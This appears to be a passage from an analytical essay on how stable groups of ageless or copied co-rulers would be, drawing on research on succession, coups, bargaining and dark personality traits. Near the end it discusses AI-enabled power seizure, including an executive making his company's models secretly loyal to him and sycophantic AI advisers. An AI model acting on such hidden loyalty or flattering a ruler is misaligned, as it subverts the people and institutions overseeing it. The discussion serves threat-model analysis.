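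Monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence, since a coup can put a brother on the throne. Even so, elected kings were safer than kings whose brothers were next in line, and Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is better off with no clear heir than with one of his own age.

Some young heirs were poor war leaders. Foreign enemies at first removed more monarchs under primogeniture than under the other rules, and this reversed only after two or three centuries. Later work by the same two researchers, quoted in the blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, covers 28 states over 800 years. It looks only at monarchs who died naturally, since no rival chose when they died, and finds that a succession substantially raised the risk of civil war.

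Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein argue in *Countering Coups* (2017) that succession rules make coup attempts against modern dictators less likely, because ambitious insiders who expect a turn in power gain more by waiting than by plotting. Perhaps only dictators who don't fear a coup can safely adopt such rules, so Frantz and Stein also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects coups only through its effect on the rules. They reached the same conclusion.

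Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice president as successor were more likely to change leaders peacefully. A vice president controls money and posts, which discourages rivals, while naming a successor without such resources did little to help. In an earlier version, which the New Economic School in Moscow summarised in 2017, Meng found that power has very rarely passed within a family in dictatorships since 1946. Jason Brownlee, in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 dictators who were not monarchs. A ruler who had risen through a party was usually succeeded by someone from it, but elites that had never chosen a leader through a party accepted the ruler's son.

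Named heirs have made regimes steadier on the whole, despite Herz's warning. Much of the benefit came from barons and ministers, who stayed loyal because they expected the next ruler to keep paying them. A ruler with obedient machines has no barons to reassure, but his fellow rulers would still need to know who would command those machines after him.

### Ruling without growing old

On 3 September 2025, a live television broadcast picked up Vladimir Putin's and Xi Jinping's interpreters as the two leaders walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter told Xi that people could replace their organs repeatedly, grow younger and perhaps even become immortal. Xi answered that some people expected humans to live to 150 this century. Both men were 72, and Putin later confirmed the conversation. The exchange is better evidence of their interest in living longer than of what medicine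 can do, since new organs wouldn't stop a brain from ageing. Xi had already removed the limit on presidential terms, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warned in 2021 that his failure to name a successor could lead to a crisis.

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to dictators living longer and getting better at staying in power.

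The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that death has been one of the main checks on tyranny. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, he argued in 2008 that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping opened up China's economy after Mao died. In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

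The researcher Anders Sandberg disagreed on the same podcast. He had fitted a statistical model to records of political leaders to separate the effect of ageing from other reasons for losing power. Removing ageing from the model lengthened the average dictator's rule by only about four years, from roughly 12 to 16. He said most dictators lose power to the people around them before they can die of natural causes.

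The two men's estimates differ greatly. Caplan's 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would have kept power for the 65 years after his actual death implies about a 0.3% risk of losing it each year. If an ageless dictator lasted 16 years on average, with a constant risk of losing power, his chance of lasting 65 more years would be under 2%. But Stalin was far from average, and the two men were answering different questions.

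The average may also be the wrong figure to worry about. Suppose one dictator in fifty were secure enough to rule for 1,000 years, and the rest ruled for 12. A country that always had a dictator would then spend nearly two-thirds of its time under the secure ones. Sandberg's records can't rule this out, because in the past even the most secure dictator died of old age.

Death also changes less than Caplan's examples suggest. *When Dictators Die* (2016) found that regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office, because the people who remain have privileges to protect. The Soviet and Chinese regimes survived Stalin and Mao, although their policies changed greatly. For a ruling group without followers, policy matters more than the regime's survival, since policy would depend only on the rulers' own opinions.

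### How often a place would fall vacant

Rulers who don't age can still die in accidents or by violence. If five rulers each had a 1% chance of dying every year, one would die about every 20 years on average, and the chance of at least one death within 50 years would be 92%. European monarchs in the eleventh century faced a similar risk from murder alone. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose figures Kokkonen and Sundell cite, counted 1.1 murders for every 100 years they ruled, compared with 0.19 in the eighteenth century.

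| Yearly risk to each of five rulers | Average wait for the first death | Chance of a death within 50 years | Average time until one is left, with no replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 years | 92% | 128 years |
| 0.19% | 105 years | 38% | 675 years |
| 0.01% | 2,000 years | 2.5% | about 13,000 years |

A group that never replaced its dead would therefore shrink to one ruler even if nobody plotted. The table assumes that rulers die independently, but a bomb in the council room could kill several at once. The risks might also grow if AI sped up politics. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that wars and shifts of power would happen faster if thinking sped up, so people might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year.

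The rulers with 3, 4 and 5 units of force are safe from one another only while all three live. If ruler 5 dies and his machines stop working, ruler 4 can expel ruler 3. If ruler 3 or ruler 4 dies, ruler 5 can take everything. Ruler 4 would therefore gain from ruler 5's death, and ruler 5 from the death of either rival, but ruler 3 would gain from neither. The balance would survive if a dead ruler's machines passed intact to one heir, but then the heir, rather than a rival, would have a motive to kill him.

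If the survivors shared out a dead ruler's property, all of them would have a motive for murder. With five equal rulers, each survivor's share would rise from 20% to 25%, as in a tontine, an old form of investment in which the survivors' payments grew as other members died. Suppose each ruler had a 1% chance a year of dying in a real accident and a 0.25% chance of being murdered in a way that looked like one. Only one death in five would be a murder, but the survivors would have reason to suspect each other after every death. The rulers could agree to destroy a dead colleague's weapons and give his other resources to people outside the group, so that none of them became richer. In the example of three rulers, though, one survivor could still expel the other even if the dead ruler's weapons were destroyed.

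### Rivals who can't outlast a ruler

Tullock's remedy depends on ageing. A crown prince of 20 can wait for a father of 45 to die, but his youth is no advantage if neither of them grows old. Peace in Zhou's model also depends on ageing, since the ruler and his heir make peace when the ruler's health fails. Zhou found that if the ruler stays healthy for long enough, some chance of conflict remains, even when the heir starts out weak and tries to avoid attention. The model assumes that every ruler eventually dies of old age, so it doesn't cover one who never does, but such a ruler would never reach the stage at which he and his heir want the same thing.

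An heir has more reason to rebel if the ruler does not age. Suppose the heir gets nothing until he inherits, values each year 3% less than the one before, has a 1% risk of dying each year, and loses everything if a coup fails. If the ruler will die in ten years, waiting is worth 67% as much to the heir as having the throne now, so he should rebel only if his chance of success is above 67%. If the ruler is ageless but has a 1% risk of dying each year, waiting is worth only 20%, so even a coup with a 25% chance of success is better than waiting.

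Most co-rulers would have more to lose than this heir. If he already lived half as well as the ruler, he would need a 60% chance of success to justify a coup against an ageless ruler and 84% against an ageing one. So agelessness still makes a coup more tempting, though much less so for someone who is comfortable.

Long life could also make rulers more careful with each other. An old ruler 3 could risk helping ruler 4 expel ruler 5, since he might die before ruler 4 turned on him. If he has ten years to live, he gains by joining as long as ruler 4 then spares him for about six years. If he does not age, has a 1% risk of dying each year and values future years as much as this one, ruler 4 would have to spare him for nearly 90 years for him to gain.

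Rulers could limit how long anyone holds the top post, which would give rivals a reason to wait. Egorov and Sonin describe a party in which three factions have 3, 4 and 5 units of power and the leader's faction gains one unit in every period. They have in mind Mexico's ruling party before 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party after Mao. When the strongest faction reaches 7, it equals the other two combined, so they replace its leader before it can reach 8. Leaders therefore change regularly even if nobody dies. The arrangement works only while the leader's gains are small and visible, which may not be true of gains in AI.

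### Rulers with copies

Computers might one day run a whole-brain emulation, a software model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as he does. Nobody has done this with a human brain. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it plausible that emulation will follow soon after AGI. Until then, a ruler could leave his share to an AI system that had learned his opinions. The system might not want the share for itself, but the other rulers might find it hard to deal with if it could never change its mind.

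A ruler could protect himself against death by storing copies of himself. If he kept copies in three places, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaced any lost copies every year, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. If he were killed, he would lose only the memories he had formed since the last backup. His rivals would gain less from a surprise attack, which favours peace. But he would also risk less by starting a war, and fear for his own life may be one of the few reasons a ruler who always wants more would accept a settlement.

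A ruler's backup could also be stolen. A rival who got hold of it could put the same offer to it a thousand times, in different words, and learn the smallest share the ruler would accept. Suppose rulers A and B would both rather give A any share between 0.5 and 0.7 of what they dispute than fight. If B had a copy of A, he would know that he could offer A barely more than 0.5. The theft would remove one cause of war, uncertainty about what the other side will accept, but A would probably end up with a smaller share.

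Egorov and Sonin model a victor's choice between killing a defeated rival and sparing him. Sparing him is dangerous if he can return, and they think this helps explain why dynastic monarchs, who can't give up a claim by birth, have been more likely than military dictators to execute their predecessors. A ruler with a hidden backup could return even after his execution. The victor might decide that killing him was pointless and make terms, or might search computers worldwide for copies.

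### One ruler or several

If each co-ruler had one vote, a ruler could gain votes by copying himself. One of five rulers could make five copies, and together they would hold six of the ten votes. The group could prevent this by giving each original ruler one vote to share with his copies, but they would then have to agree on how to cast it.

Counting force instead of people would stop this trick, since copying a man doesn't copy his robots. But the outcome would still depend on how his copies behave. Suppose the ruler with 5 units of force divides them equally between two copies. If the copies always act together, nothing changes, and the rulers with 3 and 4 units still leave each other and the copies alone. If each copy cares only about his own share, the rulers with 3 and 4 can invite one copy to help expel the other. His share of the total would rise from 21% to 26%, and the new group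 of 2.5, 3 and 4 would be safe, since none of them has more force than the other two combined. Both copies would have the same reason to accept, and neither could know which of them the others would ask first.

Whether copies of a ruler become rivals depends largely on what the original wanted. If he wanted the galaxies full of happy people, his copies share that goal whichever of them is in charge, but if he wanted to rule in person, each copy will want the same position. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects copies of one person to form clans that trust each other much more than they trust strangers. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that competition would favour groups of brain emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could make it easier to solve global problems of cooperation, but could also threaten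 human values. A ruler who became such a group would have staff he could trust completely, which no dictator has had. Both arguments are conjecture about a technology that doesn't exist.

Copies might also come to disagree. If two copies each had a 1% chance a year of changing their minds about something worth fighting over, the chance that neither had done so after 50 years would be only 37%. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that a fresh copy of the original mind, started up to settle a hard question, might strongly disagree with what its successors had come to endorse. After two centuries, the copy in command would have a good reason not to start up the founder's stored mind, because the founder might be appalled by him.

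### Which copy inherits

Pretenders have troubled successions before. In 1605 a man who claimed to be Dmitry, a son of Ivan the Terrible who had died as a boy, took the Russian throne with Polish help. Moscow's nobles had him killed the next year. A second man claiming to be Dmitry soon appeared, and the first one's widow accepted him as her husband. If a ruler were copied, several claimants could truthfully say they remembered being him. This could happen by accident, for example if his guards wrongly believed he was dead and started his backup.

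A ruler's colleagues would need a rule for recognising only one copy of him at a time. They might require several rulers to approve before anyone activated a backup, which would prevent a ruler from multiplying in secret. But those rulers could then make a death permanent by withholding approval, which would restore the incentive for murder. If his own machines could activate the backup without approval, he would be safer, but the others could not know how many copies of him existed.

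## Ambition, rivalry for rank and the character of rulers

Any two people who each wanted to command in person would be rivals for a single post, even if they were copies of the same ruler. Bargaining theory usually assumes that rulers want something they can divide and that they weigh it calmly against the risks of a fight. But some rulers may want to rank above everyone else, as OpenAI's founders suspected of one another, and the sort of person who gets close to absolute power may not be calm.

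### Rivalry for rank

Suppose two equally strong rulers are competing for a prize worth 1, and each cares only about how far ahead of the other he is. An even split is worth 0 to each. If they fight and destroy a tenth of the prize, the winner ends up 0.9 ahead and the loser 0.9 behind, which at even odds also averages 0, so neither expects to lose anything by fighting. This would be true even if the fight destroyed 99% of the prize, because the winner's lead and the loser's deficit would shrink equally. Fearon expected rivals to settle because war destroys part of what they are fighting over, but that loss gives these two rulers no reason to settle.

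Two rulers who no longer represent any constituency have no reason to want a fight, but it would take very little to start one. If each thought he had a 51% chance of winning, both would prefer to fight. If they agreed that A had a 60% chance of winning, A would accept no less than a 59% share and B would concede no more than that, so only a 59–41 split would keep the peace.

Few people care only about rank. The table covers two equally strong rulers who care about rank but also value their own shares in proportion to their size. As before, a fight destroys a tenth of the prize.

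| What each ruler values | Shares for A that both accept | Chance of winning above which a ruler would rather fight than split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Only his own share | 45% to 55% | 55.6% |
| His share and his lead equally | 48.3% to 51.7% | 51.9% |
| His lead four times as much as his share | 49.4% to 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Only his lead | 50% exactly | 50% |

Abundance doesn't widen these ranges. A ruler who wants comfort may be satisfied with half of a vast fortune, but one who wants to be first will still mind having six billion galaxies when his neighbour has seven billion.

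Fear for his own life could restrain a ruler who cares only about his lead over a rival. Suppose he values his life as much as owning everything while his rival owns nothing, and a fight has a one in four chance of killing him. If the same is true of his rival, both would accept any split that gives each of them between 37.5% and 62.5%. Rulers with backups of themselves would lose most of this fear.

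Rulers might also have less reason to resent each other if they competed in different rankings, as chess and tennis champions do. One could hold the most territory while another had the finest cities or the most admirers. This is conjecture, and it would hold only if each ruler cared most about a ranking in which he was ahead.

### Spite

Spite goes further than rivalry, because a spiteful person will accept harm to themselves to make someone else worse off. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits and the long-term future, reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 21% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two.

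Someone who would only just accept a punch so that his enemy receives two gives harm to his enemy half the weight of equal harm to himself. He has the same preferences as a ruler in the second row of the table, who values his share and his lead equally. Two such people could still make a deal, though only within a narrow range of terms. At even odds, they would prefer to fight only if each would take a punch so that the other received less than one. Spite of the kind that a fifth of people admit to would therefore not prevent a bargain by itself, but spite combined with a little overconfidence would.

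Nearly 17% of the same respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Taken literally, this is spite that no division of resources could satisfy. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the statement is about people they already hate, while co-rulers may not hate each other.

### Who reaches the top

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel and self-obsessed people often rise to power. They focus on four traits that psychologists call dark:

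- Machiavellianism, or manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy, which combines callousness and lack of guilt with impulsiveness
- sadism

Hitler, Mao and Stalin are the main examples of leaders with dark traits. Stalin repeatedly turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Historians may look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm, though, and extremist ideologies have probably mattered much more than personality. Some people who rose within autocracies, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, did far less damage.

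Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, tried to measure how autocrats differ in personality from other candidates. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates from 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six raters per candidate and two questions per trait. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump. On a scale from 0 to 4, these 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, against 2.15 for the others. The gaps in narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18) were smaller.

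Nai and Toros report effect sizes of 0.51 to 0.67 for the three traits, using a simplified formula that suits groups of equal size. With 14 autocrats and a comparison group of 143, the gaps are large, between 0.9 and 1.2 standard deviations. But the raters judged reputations from a distance, and on average they leaned slightly to the left while all 14 autocrats were on the right. Against other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy fell from 0.9 points to 0.5. Nai and Toros also chose the 14 themselves, from leaders with a bellicose style whom observers commonly call autocrats, so the raters were bound to find them disagreeable. All 14 had won power through elections, so the comparison leaves out the leaders of China and North Korea.

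Politicians' ratings of themselves give mixed results. *What is malevolence?* reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point measure of dark traits, although they had good reason to flatter themselves. But Nai and Toros cite research in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility.

Among leaders in general, narcissism and psychopathic tendencies are only weakly linked to leadership. *Narcissism and Leadership*, which pooled earlier studies, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion explains, but are no better or worse at leading. Another review covered 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. Landay and Harms, two of its researchers, think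 the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that companies fail to screen out men with such tendencies.

Even weak selection could matter in a small group, because one difficult member may be enough to upset it. *What is malevolence?* cites a review that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% among managers, executives and some other professionals. At these rates, a random group of five would include at least one person with psychopathy about 21% of the time if drawn from all adults, and about 50% of the time if drawn from the managers and professionals. The rates depend heavily on the test and its cut-off. Prevalence among adults is only 1.2% when measured with a checklist that gives more weight to crime.

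### Narcissists in wars and negotiations

Harden (2021), in *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, examined 11 wars and 19 American presidents, from William McKinley to George W. Bush. Harden estimated each president's narcissism from personality questionnaires in which biographers and other experts had described him as he was five years before taking office. Lyndon Johnson scored highest and McKinley lowest. Each additional standard deviation of narcissism multiplied the odds that the country was at war in a given year by about 3.6, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 8.5.

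The estimate depends heavily on the Vietnam War. Johnson and Richard Nixon, who ranked first and third for narcissism, account for about 45% of all the days that these presidents spent at war, nearly all of them in that war. Theodore Roosevelt ranked second but fought no war that met Harden's definition, while Harry Truman scored below average and spent 1,063 days at war. When Harden tried a statistical model that assumes less about how long wars last, most versions gave no statistically significant result. The people who rated the presidents' narcissism also knew how each presidency had turned out.

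Harden's explanation is more relevant to co-rulers than the numbers are. He argues that narcissists take refusals personally, keep their strategy when it fails, and may refuse out of spite to lower their demands. Nixon described a North Vietnamese offensive as a test "clearly designed to take the measure of me". He had expected his strategy to end the war within six months, but he pursued it for years after his advisers began to doubt it. Dwight Eisenhower, who scored low on narcissism, visited Korea in secret after his election and had an armistice by July 1953. Stalin's death that March helped, so character does not fully explain the difference.

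Each side in a war usually learns how strong the other is, which helps them agree on terms. Harden (2023) argues in *Looking Like a Winner*, the published version of the research, that narcissists essentially ignore what the fighting reveals, because accepting it would make them look like losers. In *On Narcissism and War*, Harden (2022) adds that they keep raising their demands. Presidents also had voters to impress, but Harden thinks a narcissist cares about re-election only when he believes it is at risk. A narcissistic ruler who no longer has any constituency might therefore still want to look strong to the other rulers.

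Experiments on negotiation show milder effects. The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and “Dark” Personality Traits* describes an experiment in which pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a family firm. Students who scored high on psychopathy took a larger share of the available gains, but they were worse at finding terms that made both sides better off. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Pairs in which both students scored high did slightly worse together, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

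Ferrero (2005), in *The Light and Dark Side of Narcissism*, reports that narcissists won more money in a short negotiation but misread their partners' feelings, and that their partners rated them lower on warmth and trust. This would matter more to co-rulers, who would have to deal with one another repeatedly, than to strangers in a laboratory. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein pooled many negotiation studies and found that intelligence and personality predict outcomes, contrary to a long-standing view that they hardly matter.

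### Whether power attracts such people or makes them

Dark traits could be common among rulers because people who have them seek power, or because power changes people. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* supports the first explanation. In three experiments with 981 people in all, those who scored high on dark traits responded to doubts about themselves with hostility towards others, which made them keener to lead. Althaus and Baumann add that where politics is violent, people reluctant to murder or betray others are at a disadvantage.

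They also accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite two studies. In experiments by Bendahan and colleagues (2015), leaders decided how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers or more options more often enriched themselves in ways that cost the group money. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them over time. In surveys by Cislak and colleagues (2018), people with power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while control over one's own life had no such association, though surveys can't show which came first. Bendahan's results can't fully separate a change of character from a change of opportunity, because a leader with more options can do more of what he always wanted.

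More famous experiments on power have held up poorly. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards abused students playing prisoners, and Zimbardo concluded that the role had changed them. In recordings made public decades later, his "warden" urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison with the BBC in 2001, without such coaching. Their guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners soon overthrew the system.

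Key results of an experiment on merely feeling powerful also failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, after testing 42 people, that holding an expansive posture for two minutes raised people's testosterone and their willingness to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015 and found that the postures made people feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their willingness to take risks. Carney later said that she no longer believed the effect was real.

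There is little good evidence that power transforms people within minutes or days, and experiments can't show what decades of it would do. Co-rulers would need to know whether power mainly attracts the wrong people or slowly corrupts everybody, because the remedies differ. If it mainly attracts the wrong people, it matters most who founds the group. If it slowly corrupts everybody, a decent founder who never aged would be the greater worry, and limits on time in office would help more than careful choice.

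### Whether AI would select the same people

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that people willing to seize power for themselves and a small group are more likely than others to have dark traits. However, seizing power through AI might require less manipulation of allies and less desire to dominate people than past coups did, and it might reward technical understanding and early recognition of the stakes. If so, the people who took power would resemble capable engineers more than Stalin.

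The character of such rulers depends largely on how they take power. A head of state who used robot soldiers to seize power illegally would already have been through whatever selection ordinary politics involves. An executive who made his company's models secretly loyal to him would need few allies, but he would have to deceive his colleagues for months or years, which takes considerable Machiavellianism. Both would also have to be willing to seize power in such a way.

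If power were easier to seize, a larger share of those who seized it would be ordinary people, but there would be more seizures. Suppose 5% of those in a position to seize power have strongly dark traits, and 20% of them would do it, compared with 2% of the rest. About a third of the people who seized power would then have such traits. If AI made it so easy that 40% of those with dark traits and 10% of the rest would do it, the share with dark traits would fall to about one in six, but seizures would be four times as common.

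Davidson also suggests that a ruler might act more morally once his power was secure. People often behave badly because they gain from it, and someone who already led the world amid great abundance would have less to gain by mistreating others. This applies better to a single ruler than to a group, since a co-ruler whose rivals are armed is not secure and might still gain from suspicion and deceit.

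### Ruthless rulers who can keep a deal

The bargaining models don't require kindness, so a callous co-ruler might be a reliable partner as long as keeping the deal served him. Althaus and Baumann distinguish callous people who are impulsive from those who plan carefully and control themselves, and think the careful ones are probably more dangerous to the world. The careful ones might also be better at keeping agreements with their equals. According to ASCoR (2020)'s summary of Nai and Toros's research, Putin scored relatively high on strategic planning, unlike most of the other strongmen.

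Impatience does more damage to a deal than selfishness. Suppose two rulers share output worth 1 a year equally. Either could cheat and take a whole year's output, but permanent conflict would follow, worth 0.45 a year to each. A ruler who values each year 5% less than the one before would keep the deal, and one who values it 15% less would cheat. The threshold is about 9%. Short-sighted members can similarly break up a junta by helping to expel a colleague who protects them.

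But patience also makes long plots worthwhile. If a plot would cost a ruler a fifth of his income for ten years and then give him everything, it would be worthwhile for anyone who discounts the future by less than about 16% a year. Other rulers can trust a patient and ruthless ruler not to grab power suddenly, but they can't trust him not to build it up slowly and secretly, as Svolik describes.

Overconfidence can lead even patient rulers to war, and Althaus and Baumann cite research linking it to narcissism and Machiavellianism.

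Distrust can also prevent a deal, since a ruler who expects to be cheated may prefer to fight. Machiavellians are good at planning ahead, but they are defined partly by a belief that people are there to be exploited, so they may also be the slowest rulers to trust a treaty. Trusting too easily is no safer. Churchill once said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

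AI advisers could make up for some of these faults. Davidson expects people to be worse than very capable AI systems at handling threats and commitments, but thinks a person who followed AI advice could do as well. An adviser could show an overconfident ruler that his odds were only even, or show an impatient one what he would lose by cheating. It could not help with a desire for rank or with spite, because a ruler who wants his rival beneath him is not misjudging the odds. A narcissist might also ignore the advice. Harden thinks Putin surrounds himself with sycophants, and a ruler who could have AI advisers built to order might likewise choose ones that always told him he was winning.
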